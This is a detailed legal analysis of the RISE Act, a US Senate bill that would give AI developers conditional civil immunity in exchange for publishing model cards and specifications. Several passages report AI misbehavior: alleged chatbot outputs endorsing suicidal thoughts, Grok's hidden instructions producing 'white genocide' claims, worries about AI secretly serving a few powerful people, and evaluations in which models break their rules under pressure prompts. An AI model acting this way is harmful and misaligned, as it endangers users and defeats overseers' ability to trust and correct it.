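# The RISE Act: Senator Lummis's Proposal for Conditional Civil Immunity for AI Developers

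## The bill and the liability law it would change

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, or RISE Act, is a bill in the United States Senate (S. 2081) that would protect developers of artificial intelligence from certain lawsuits. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced it on 12 June 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The bill concerns civil liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, which is separate from criminal law.

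The bill offers AI developers conditional immunity, or a safe harbor, which protects them from lawsuits only while they meet stated conditions. The immunity would cover civil suits over errors an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product and keep both current. The model card covers the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The model specification contains the instructions that set its intended behavior. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. Publishing is voluntary, but a developer that chose not to publish would remain open to the lawsuits it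 could face today.

### Suing over a missed tumor

The size of that exposure depends on unsettled law. For example, suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan with the help of an AI product. The software marks the scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, but the patient has a tumor. By the time another doctor finds it, the cancer has spread, and the patient sues.

The patient's obvious claim is against the radiologist, for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. Negligence means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. For a doctor, that is roughly the care a competent physician in the same specialty would have given with the same resources. Competent radiologists miss some tumors, so a wrong reading alone does not prove malpractice. The patient has to show, usually through expert witnesses, that a competent radiologist would have caught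 this tumor and that catching it would have changed the outcome. If the radiologist is a hospital employee, the hospital may have to pay as well.

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the radiologist responsible when software suggests a diagnosis and the radiologist confirms or rejects it. On this view, negligently accepting a bad suggestion is like misreading any other diagnostic test. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* places radiologists among the specialists whom patients already sue most over missed or delayed diagnoses. The standard of care may also rise. Once accurate AI readings are routine, a radiologist could be negligent for ignoring one.

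The patient could also sue the developer for negligence. The patient would have to prove that, more likely than not, the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. Until the 1910s, injured consumers often lost because they had no contract with the manufacturer, but courts have since dropped that requirement, so duty is now rarely the obstacle. The developer might have breached its duty by training its model on scans from a narrow group of patients and never checking how it performed on anyone else.

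Causation is the difficult part of the claim. A radiologist read the same scan and could have overruled the software, so the developer will argue that the radiologist's reading caused the harm. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes the same problem more generally. Developers, data providers, hospitals and clinicians all contribute to the result, and because the tools are opaque, it is hard to tell whether the output was faulty or someone misused a sound one. HLC found no clear framework so far in cases against AI developers.

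Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, because a seller is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. American courts began adopting this rule in the 1960s, largely because consumers had trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. The classic formulation is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, under which the seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care".

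The patient would still have to prove a defect, and one missed tumor would not be enough by itself. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, a concept that fits software awkwardly because every copy is normally the same. A design defect is present in every copy. The patient might argue that the model is unreasonably dangerous because it misses a whole class of tumors. A marketing defect is an inadequate warning or instruction, such as a failure to disclose that the product performs badly on scans from older machines.

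### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability applies to products, not services, and courts have not settled which software is. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a traditional reluctance to treat software and other intangible goods as products. In health care, the usual reasoning has been that such software only makes a recommendation and the physician decides, so it looks more like a service. A court that followed this reasoning would dismiss the patient's strict liability claim without considering whether the model was defective.

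Few court decisions directly address AI liability. To study how courts handle these disputes, Stanford scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha had to include cases about conventional software, analyzing more than 800 tort cases in all, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*.

The most prominent move the other way came in May 2025, a month before Lummis introduced her bill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court in Florida held that an AI chatbot can be a product in a design defect claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*). The court had only refused to dismiss the suit. It did not find the chatbot defective, and a trial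 court's ruling does not bind other courts.

The same dispute is now under way in consolidated California cases, where plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, the National Law Review reports. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", which could defeat the product claims if the court accepts that description. Plaintiffs can also win without a ruling that the software is a product. In another California case, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 over addictive platform features, although SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court declined to extend product liability to those features. Whether product liability applies to large language models was still an open question that month, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

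All of these suits involve people who used the technology directly. The patient in the scan case is in a weaker position, because the argument that "the software only advises and the doctor decides" is strongest when a doctor actually makes the decision.

Federal law already shields some makers of medical technology from liability under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims over the safety or effectiveness of a medical device that has received premarket approval, the most demanding review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused the same protection for a device with "510(k)" clearance, a lighter review based on similarity to a device already on the market. As of 2024, nearly all AI medical devices in the US had come through 510(k), so their makers can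 still be sued. The RISE Act would give these makers protection similar to that in *Riegel* in return for disclosure, without an agency first judging whether the product is safe.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

The closest match to the bill in existing law is the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug or device maker meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. Courts reason that the prescribing doctor knows the individual patient and can judge which risks matter. The doctor must then inform the patient, and a doctor who does not can be sued for malpractice or lack of informed consent.

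Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may protect an AI developer whose product advises a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a medical record system. When a chatbot advises patients directly, there is no intermediary, so the protection does not apply.

The doctrine fits AI imperfectly even when a clinician uses the tool. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* traces the doctrine to the assumptions that doctors can translate general warnings into a judgment about one patient and that makers had no practical way to warn patients themselves. Generative AI weakens the first assumption. If a model makes a fluent argument from invented evidence, a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to spot the failure. This is less of a problem with the scan, which the radiologist can examine independently, though the reasons for the software's conclusion may still be opaque.

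Under both the doctrine and the RISE Act, the maker informs the professional, and the professional answers to the client. But the doctrine covers only failure-to-warn claims, while the bill would bar claims over errors of any kind. Suppose a developer told a radiologist plainly that its product often misses small tumors close to the heart, and the patient had such a tumor. Under the doctrine, the patient's claim that the developer should have warned them fails, but the patient can still argue that the design was defective or that the developer tested the model carelessly. Under the bill, those claims would fail too if the developer had met the conditions and had not been reckless.

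The bill would also extend the idea beyond medicine to law, finance and any other field whose practitioners meet its definition of a learned professional. As a federal statute, it would override state law wherever the immunity applied.

The bill would not change the patient's malpractice claim against the radiologist, but that claim depends on fault. If the radiologist read the scan as carefully as any competent colleague would have, the claim would fail, and because the developer would be immune, the patient may have nobody left to sue.

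### Lummis's reasons

Lummis set out her case in the bill's findings and in a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Her main argument is that uncertainty about who is liable when AI errs impedes its responsible use in professional work. According to the release, developers face legal risk "even when their tools are used responsibly by trained, licensed professionals", and a patchwork of state liability rules discourages investment in AI for professionals. The findings do not include the point about state rules.

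Lummis's remaining reason is that many AI systems come with little information about their capabilities, limits and default instructions. This makes it hard for a doctor or lawyer to judge when to rely on one, and hard for the legal system to allocate responsibility afterwards. The bill therefore offers developers immunity in exchange for disclosure.

The split over software shows that the uncertainty is real, but it is less clear that developers have been harmed by it, since courts have been reluctant to hold makers of health software liable. The findings include no figures and no example of a product that a developer held back. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, warned that outsized liability concerns can make decisions about AI innovation and adoption too conservative. But hospitals and clinicians largely make the adoption decisions, and the bill would not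 reduce the liability of a hospital that only buys the software or a doctor who uses it. The patchwork argument is similarly limited, because immune developers would get one national rule while the professionals using their products would still be subject to each state's malpractice law.

According to the press release, the bill clarifies that professionals keep a legal duty to verify an AI system's outputs and stand behind their advice, but no operative provision does this. Although the findings mention professionals' obligation to understand their tools, and the definition of a learned professional includes independent judgment, the section that would change the law deals only with developers. Radiologists' duty to check the software's output comes from existing malpractice law.

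### History and present status

Lummis introduced the bill in the Senate, which referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and it has stayed there. As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, showed no cosponsors and no action after the introduction. In June, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" and showed no House version. In July, PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or amendments.

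Lummis's bill shares its short name with S. 3589, the Respond, Innovate, Succeed, and Empower Act, a separate bill that has moved further. S. 3589 reached the Senate's legislative calendar in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

Lummis's bill would apply to acts and omissions from 1 December 2025 onward. That date has passed, so the bill would apply retroactively if Congress enacted it unchanged. Any serious attempt to pass it would probably start by changing the date.

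Several newer proposals would instead expand AI developers' liability. Steptoe lists the AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. In October 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The same month, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Each bill would also reduce the uncertainty Lummis complains of, but by making developers answerable for harm.

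S. 2081 will soon lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce the proposal under a new number, and it would start over in committee. Lummis will not be able to reintroduce it because her term ends with this Congress. She announced in December 2025 that she would not seek another, according to Roll Call's *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026* (2025). Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the House, won the seat on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming* (2026). Hageman has her own AI bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, but it would let citizens sue over federal pressure on AI providers and does not address errors in professional work.

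## Whom the immunity would protect, and from which lawsuits

The immunity is in a single sentence of the bill, section 4(a), which covers an AI product's errors "when used by a learned professional" to serve a client. Its reach depends mainly on how section 3 defines developer, learned professional, client and error. The bill does not define "used", which causes some of the hardest problems.

### Developers, professionals and clients

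A company is a developer if it creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls the product's design or intended uses, or sells the product under its own brand even when another company built the underlying technology. In the scan case, the developers could include a laboratory that trained a general model, a start-up that adapted it to chest scans and a vendor that sold the result under its own name.

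Each developer would apparently have to qualify for the immunity separately, because section 4(a) protects a developer only if "the developer" has published the required documents. A patient might therefore be able to sue the vendor but not the start-up. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) expects engineers to check that every upstream supplier has published its documents, since a missing one could expose the team deploying the product to liability. It is unclear from the bill whether a vendor could rely on its supplier's documents or would have to publish its own.

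A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' scans has modified it, so the hospital would also be a developer. It could claim immunity for the model's errors, but probably not for a radiologist's careless reading, which is a human error. A lawyer who gives a chatbot standing instructions has arguably modified it too. The definition sets no minimum for how much someone must modify a product, although someone who only contributes to its creation must do so "substantially".

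A learned professional must be an individual who has specialized training and a federal or state license or certification, owes clients a duty of care, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A hospital or law firm cannot qualify, because it is not an individual, and neither can a doctor whose only license is Canadian. The bill does not list professions. Lummis's press release mentions engineers, but many engineers in industry have no license, so the immunity would not cover errors in their work.

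A client is a person or company that engages a professional, relies on the professional's advice, and has a relationship with the professional that professional standards govern. An unconscious emergency room patient fits this definition poorly because the patient has neither engaged anyone nor relied on any advice. A court would probably still treat the patient as a client, since it would be odd for a developer's immunity to depend on whether the patient was conscious.

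The immunity would apply even when the person suing is not the professional's client. Suppose a licensed engineer uses an AI product to check a bridge design for a construction company. The product misses a flaw, and the bridge collapses while a driver is crossing it. Because the engineer was using the product to serve a client, the driver could not sue the developer over the error.

### Errors and ordinary negligence

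The bill defines two kinds of error. The first is an output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The second is a failure to perform a task that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the failure. A missed tumor would probably count as both.

Foreseeable harm is also part of the definition of negligence, so the immunity would cover ordinary negligence, such as a developer's failure to test its product on scans from older machines when any careful company would have done so. Section 4(b) supports this reading because it withdraws the immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct but not for negligence.

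The lawyer Felix Shipkevich reads the bill as aimed at strict liability for unpredictable outputs, but it would bar negligence claims as well as strict liability claims. For false outputs, his reading is close to the reverse of the text. A developer would have immunity for a false output only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm, or if the product also failed at a task it claimed to perform. The rule on failed tasks could still cover failures that surprised everyone. A developer may also foresee harm without being able to predict the exact output, as when it knows that its model will invent some court cases but not which ones.

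A patient might try to avoid the immunity by suing over the developer's careless testing instead of the resulting error. This argument looks weak because section 4(b) describes the immunity as covering the developer's own "acts or omissions" when they are not reckless or willful. That wording makes little sense if careless testing was never covered.

Because a defendant who claims an immunity usually has to show that it applies, the definition might also require a developer to argue that its product made an error and that the harm was foreseeable. In many cases the developer could rely on the patient's own allegations instead. But if it made the argument itself and the immunity then failed for another reason, such as a missing document, it would have to defend the product it had just described as faulty.

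Some harmful outputs are not errors. A legal research tool might reveal one client's confidential files to another in an output that is accurate and complete. The client whose files were revealed could sue, unless the product had been represented as able to keep files separate. In that case, the leak would be a failed task and the immunity would apply.

### Recklessness, fraud and state law

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. If a developer's tests showed that its product missed most small tumors close to the heart, and the developer hid the results and sold the product for cancer screening anyway, the patient could still sue. A developer that carelessly failed to run the test would probably be only negligent, and therefore immune. The bill does not define recklessness, and some states also recognize gross negligence, an extreme lack of care that may fall short of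 recklessness. Where courts distinguish between the two, a grossly negligent developer would remain immune.

Disclosure can help either side under this exception. A patient who alleges recklessness will usually try to prove that the developer knew about the risk, and a published list of failure modes is good evidence that it did. The developer would answer that it did not disregard the risk, because it warned doctors. That argument is stronger when a warned doctor can catch the failure.

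Section 4(d) preempts any state-law claim against an immune developer over an error in professional work, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use.

The exemption covers misrepresentation only if it is knowing. A developer might advertise that its product finds 95% of tumors when the true figure is 80%. If the developer knew the true figure, the exemption would preserve a misrepresentation claim. If a sloppy test had led it to believe the higher figure, the claim would be for negligent misrepresentation, and the bill would bar it.

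The preemption clause covers only claims against developers, so state licensing rules would stay in force and professionals would get no immunity. VentureBeat nonetheless describes Lummis's approach as one in which neither developers nor professionals "should be punished for honest mistakes" after doing their duty.

The bill would also impose no new duty on professionals, although the press release from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office suggests otherwise. If a doctor fails to exercise independent judgment, the bill might penalize the developer, but the doctor would face only the same malpractice claim as today.

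### Hard cases

If a radiologist approves each AI reading within seconds and never looks at the scan, the developer's immunity depends on whether the radiologist still "exercises independent professional judgment". The phrase could describe a type of person, as the other parts of the definition do. Training and a license, for example, are lasting facts about a radiologist that careless work does not change. On this reading, the developer keeps its immunity.

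The phrase could instead describe what the radiologist did with this scan. Courts generally try to give every part of a statute some effect, and a requirement that nearly every licensed radiologist met automatically would have very little effect. The words "when using tools" also suggest that the actual use matters. On this reading, the radiologist is not a learned professional for this scan, so the developer's immunity fails.

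The text slightly favors the interpretation based on actual use, but the results would be strange. A patient suing the developer would try to prove that the radiologist had not thought at all, while the developer would defend the radiologist's diligence. A patient could sue both the radiologist and the developer if the radiologist approved everything blindly, but might have nobody to sue if the radiologist was careful. Courts would have to decide whether ten seconds of attention counts as judgment. Developers could reduce the risk by making radiologists record their own findings before seeing the software's.

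Whether a developer is immune when an unlicensed assistant operates the tool depends on what "used" means. If a paralegal asks a research tool for precedents and sends the answer straight to a client, no learned professional has used the tool, and the developer is not immune. If a lawyer reviews the answer first, the developer can argue that the lawyer used the tool through the paralegal. That argument has a good chance of succeeding, because lawyers routinely delegate research and the bill does not require them to type the question themselves.

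A patient at home who asks a chatbot about a lump is outside the bill because no professional is involved, so suits like *Garcia* could continue. A clinic's chatbot that answers patients' messages on a doctor's behalf is harder to classify, because the doctor chose to use it but the patient types the messages. The developer would have a strong case for immunity if the doctor approved each reply, and a much weaker one if the chatbot sent replies the doctor hadn't read.

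AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice, raise a similar problem. An "action" by an AI product can be an error, so the definition clearly covers them. Suppose a doctor authorizes an agent to adjust prescriptions, and it doubles a patient's dose overnight before anyone reviews the change. The developer would argue that the doctor exercised judgment by deciding what to delegate, while the patient would argue that no professional had judged this dose. If courts accepted the developer's argument, the immunity could cover products that work with almost no supervision. The comparison with the learned intermediary doctrine would then fail, because no doctor would have reviewed the product's decision before it affected the patient.

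Professionals might also sue. A lawyer fined for citing invented cases might blame the research tool, but the lawyer's suit would fail just as a client's would, because section 4(a) does not limit who the plaintiff is. The bill might also bar a hospital's claim that software did not work as sold, because the definition of a failed task closely resembles a breach of warranty. A hospital could ask the developer to promise in the contract to cover its losses. Courts might hesitate to void a promise the developer made voluntarily, but the bill contains no exception for contracts.

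### Who pays a $1,000,000 verdict

Suppose the patient in the scan case suffered $1,000,000 in damages, and the developer was 60% at fault and the doctor 40%. Both defendants can pay, and no cap limits the damages. The developer was negligent but not reckless, and it has met every condition for immunity.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either defendant. A defendant who pays more than its share can then seek partial reimbursement, called contribution, from the other. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's chart *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026) lists seven states with pure joint and several liability and 14 with several-only liability, including Lummis's Wyoming. The other 29 have modified rules.

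| State rule | Is the developer immune? | Developer pays | Doctor pays | Patient's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | No | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several | Yes | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Several-only | No | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Several-only, if the jury can assign fault to the immune developer | Yes | $0 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Several-only, if the jury cannot assign fault to the immune developer | Yes | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

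The joint and several figures for cases without the immunity assume that defendants can obtain contribution in proportion to fault. Alabama generally forbids contribution, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, so a doctor there might have to bear the whole loss even under current law. An exception allows a malpractice defendant to seek indemnity from another party whose negligence was the primary cause.

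The figures with the immunity are based on the assumption that the doctor cannot obtain contribution from the developer. The bill does not mention contribution, but section 4(d) appears to bar the doctor's claim because it would be a state-law claim against a developer over an error in professional work. The doctor would still owe the full amount. The California Supreme Court's *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) restates the traditional rule that one wrongdoer's immunity does not relieve another of joint and several liability.

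In states where each defendant pays only for their own share of fault, the result depends on whether a jury can assign fault to an immune developer. If it can, the patient loses the developer's $600,000 share. Otherwise, the jury can blame only the doctor, who then owes the full amount. The bill doesn't address this, so state law would probably decide.

*Richards* shows how much the type of immunity can matter. A shipyard worker with asbestos-related lung disease, who had also smoked for decades, sued an asbestos manufacturer. The manufacturer tried to reduce its share of the damages for pain and suffering by blaming tobacco companies, which were then immune under a California statute. The court refused to allow this, though it had previously let juries assign fault to immune employers because workers' compensation replaces the right to sue them without implying that they did nothing wrong.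 But the tobacco statute reflected a judgment that the companies were not legally at fault.

Like the tobacco statute, the RISE Act offers injured people no substitute for a lawsuit, but it does not declare developers blameless. Its findings call for an "appropriate allocation of responsibility" between developers and professionals, and the immunity depends on paperwork that has no bearing on whether the developer was at fault for a particular error. A doctor could use these points to argue that the developer's share of responsibility should still count, while the patient would have to argue that it should not.

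Both of them can find support in state statutes. The Wyoming Statutes' *Comparative Fault* (2024) section counts every actor whose fault helped cause the injury, including those who aren't part of the lawsuit. Its definition of fault includes any negligent act, so the patient in Wyoming would probably lose the $600,000. The result might change if the developer were at fault only under strict liability, because the statute then counts acts that "subject an actor to" such liability, and an immune developer is arguably not subject to it.

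Arizona's statute is less clear. The Arizona Legislature's *Joint and several liability abolished* provision requires juries to consider everyone who contributed to the injury, even people the plaintiff could not have sued. But it also defines fault as an "actionable" breach of duty, and a breach for which nobody can sue may not be actionable. Utah law raises the same doubt because it also requires an actionable breach. The Utah Code's *Comparative negligence* section counts the fault of "persons immune from suit", but its *Definitions* section limits that phrase to certain employers and government bodies and their employees, so an AI developer would have to count as an ordinary nonparty.

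In many of the 29 states with modified rules, a defendant owes the full amount only if its share of fault reaches a set percentage. With a threshold of 50%, the doctor, at 40%, would owe $400,000 and the patient would lose the rest. If the jury could not count the developer's fault, the doctor's share would rise to 100%, making the doctor liable for the full amount.

In California, defendants are instead jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If each type of loss made up half of the $1,000,000 and the jury could count the immune developer's fault, the doctor would owe $500,000 for the economic losses and $200,000 for the pain and suffering. The patient would not recover the remaining $300,000. If California courts treated AI developers like the tobacco companies in *Richards*, the doctor would owe that $300,000 too.

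## What developers would have to publish

Under section 4(a), a developer avoids liability for its share of a verdict only if it has supplied the model card, the model specification and the notice to professionals. None of these documents has to show that the product works well. A developer whose software misses four tumors in ten could qualify if it disclosed that rate.

### The three disclosures

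The model card must describe the product's data, test results, uses, limits and safeguards against errors. The developer must follow industry standards and describe these at least as rigorously as its "industry peers" do, but the bill sets no fixed level of detail.

That standard changes with industry practice. If makers of radiology software begin to report accuracy separately for each type of scanner, a developer that gives only an overall figure puts its immunity at risk. But a page of generalities is enough if that is all any of them publish. The bill does not define peers either, so a start-up could compare itself with other start-ups while a patient's lawyer compares it with Google.

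The model specification includes the system prompt and any constitution, a document of principles that guides training. The bill covers a constitution even when one AI system uses it to train another. The specification also includes developers' guidance for human raters, whose scores for a model's answers steer its training.

The definition also includes "any other text or images" that the product receives and the end user cannot see. Many legal and medical products fetch documents in the background before answering, so a literal reading could cover a law firm's case files or a patient's records. A court would probably reject that reading because the first half of the definition concerns instructions "supplied by a developer".

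These requirements suit chatbots better than software that reads medical scans. A program that only marks suspicious areas on an image may have no system prompt or constitution, and its specification might contain little more than guidance to the radiologists who graded its readings. The model card matters much more than these other documents for such a product.

The notice to professionals must describe the known limitations, the failure modes and the appropriate domains of use, but it need not be public. It covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that tests little can write a short one. The model card only partly fixes this, because developers are compared with their peers on how rigorously they describe their tests, and even a weak test can be described rigorously.

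### Redactions, and who would check them

A developer may redact parts of the specification, but not the model card, and only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. It must justify each redaction in writing when it makes it. In medicine this exception is narrow. An instruction for tumor-detection software to ignore spots below a certain size might be commercially valuable, but the developer could not redact it because it affects which tumors the software reports.

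The rule has no exception for dangerous information. Suppose a chatbot's hidden instructions list specific weapon-making techniques that it must never discuss. Because the list concerns safety, the developer could not redact it and would have to publish it, rewrite the instructions or give up the immunity.

No agency would receive or review these documents, and the bill does not name a recipient for the written justifications. A court would first review them after someone was hurt and sued. The developer would then claim immunity, and the plaintiff might argue that its model card fell short of other developers' cards or that a redaction hid a safety problem. The judge could need expert witnesses on what other companies publish. A developer might therefore sell a product for years without knowing whether its paperwork qualified.

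### The 30-day update rule

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". Under section 4(c), a developer that misses this deadline loses its immunity only if the missed update proximately causes a harm after that date. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility. VentureBeat omits this condition and reports that a developer loses its immunity if it misses the deadline.

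Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its software misses tumors in images from one brand of scanner. It has until 31 March to disclose the problem but publishes nothing.

If the failure harms a patient on 20 March, section 4(c) does not remove the developer's immunity, because the deadline has not passed. If it harms another patient on 10 April, and a warning would have led the radiologist to examine that scan more closely, the developer loses its immunity from that patient's suit. But if the software overlooks a broken rib on 10 April in an image from a different scanner, the developer keeps its immunity, because the missing update had nothing to do with the harm.

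These dates can be unclear in cancer cases, because the harm develops after the error. If the software misses a tumor on 20 March and the cancer spreads in April, the patient could argue that a warning by 31 March would have led the hospital to recheck its recent scans in time.

Two other parts of the bill could end the immunity sooner. Section 4(a) protects only a developer that "continuously maintains" its model card and specification. If an outdated card does not count as maintained, even the patient harmed on 20 March could sue, without having to prove that the missing update caused the harm. That reading would leave section 4(c) with almost no purpose, so a court would more likely take "maintains" to mean keeping the documents publicly available and following the 30-day rule. A developer that took its model card offline could still lose its immunity.

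Section 4(b) does not make recklessness depend on the 30-day update deadline. A developer that knows its software is missing cancers and keeps quiet for three weeks may be reckless, though it would argue that Congress gave it 30 days.

The update rule also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to the "documentation" described in subsection (a)(1), but the notice to professionals is in (a)(2). A court would probably apply the rule to the notice anyway, because otherwise the developer would have no 30-day duty to update the document that radiologists are most likely to read.

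### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The specification requirement closely follows a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* urged every AI company to publish its system prompts, because the prompt is the easiest place to hide an instruction. A company could also build in a bias through training, though this takes longer, so the group wanted companies to publish their specifications too.

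The group was worried about political manipulation, covert advertising and, in the longer run, superhuman AI that secretly serves a few powerful people. These dangers have little to do with malpractice, but the bill would protect developers from suits over professional errors in return for a disclosure meant to expose hidden loyalties.

The group's proposal also allowed redactions with a published justification. Its example was a list of secret bomb-making techniques, which outside experts could inspect and vouch for. The bill instead permits redactions for trade secrets and does not cover material like that list.

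Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's policy lead, wrote that his team had advised Lummis's office during drafting and "tentatively endorse[s]" the bill, VentureBeat reported. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also mentions both. Kokotajlo had three reservations.

The most basic problem with the disclosure rule is that a company can accept liability and keep its specification secret. Lummis obscures this in her office's press release by saying that the bill "requires" developers to disclose their specifications, while the background notes explain that developers "may claim" immunity only if they do. In the bill's defense, a company that stays silent remains fully liable, so its patients lose nothing, and hospitals can refuse to buy from it. That is a good answer for medical software but a poor one for the dangers the AI Futures Project described, because a company hiding instructions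 to serve its chief executive would be unlikely to reveal them just to avoid lawsuits over missed tumors.

Kokotajlo also thinks 30 days could be too long in a crisis. A developer that finds a new failure mode needs time to investigate, since a hasty warning could be wrong, but a system prompt is already complete when it goes live. After a second Grok scandal in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically. Under the bill, a developer might insert an instruction, withdraw it within 30 days and never have to publish it. An episode like the one in May could begin and end within that time. A shorter deadline for prompts alone would fix this without rushing developers who are investigating failures.

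The last reservation is that companies may redact too much in the name of intellectual property. Kokotajlo would make them explain why each redaction serves the public interest, while the bill requires them only to explain why the information is a trade secret. Developers have a reason to be careful, because they could lose their immunity over one improper redaction. But immunity matters only if someone sues, and a hidden instruction that subtly promotes a company's products may never harm a client enough to prompt a lawsuit.

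### What developers already publish

Model cards are already common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card is one example, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is a longer report on safeguards, outside testing and the risk of misuse. However, Willison noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025.

Specifications and system prompts are less common. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) compared the leading developers' system prompts. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, also by Chan, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a specification. The Future of Life Institute checked Meta's system prompts in late 2025.

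| Developer | Publishes a specification or constitution? | Publishes system prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, for its web and mobile apps |
| OpenAI | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes, for Grok |
| Google DeepMind | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |

Anthropic comes closest to what the bill would require, but its published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools available to the model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The bill probably covers those descriptions. xAI's published prompts had a more serious omission, the lines that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems.

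OpenAI would have to add more than its system prompts to what it already publishes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's specification as a document written mainly for people that does not cover all of its model training or every internal policy. The specification usually describes behavior that OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which version shaped a given model. The bill would reveal the version because it covers the guiding documents a developer actually used in training.

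Companies that build on another developer's model may not be able to see the full system prompt. In August 2025, Willison used GPT-5 through the interface that OpenAI sells to other companies and supplied his own system prompt. The model could still give the date, which suggested that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions. If immunity depends on publishing the full prompt, a legal software vendor that builds on GPT-5 would need OpenAI's cooperation.

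Some developers must already assemble much of this material for Europe. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a specification that includes the system prompt. Chan argues that these companies must include the prompts for all their own systems that use the model. But those documents go to a regulator, and the code does not entitle doctors or lawyers to a copy.

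### Whether models follow their specifications

Under the bill, a developer could be immune even if its product does not follow its specification. A developer that knows of a serious departure from the specification would have to disclose it as a failure mode, but immunity could then cover the resulting errors.

OpenAI has tested how well its own models follow its specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the specification and used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

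Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used harder tests and got worse results. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. On hard constraints alone, Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's rules in none of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160. The newer GPT-5.5 took only the direct and high-pressure tests and broke OpenAI's rules in 31.7% of them.

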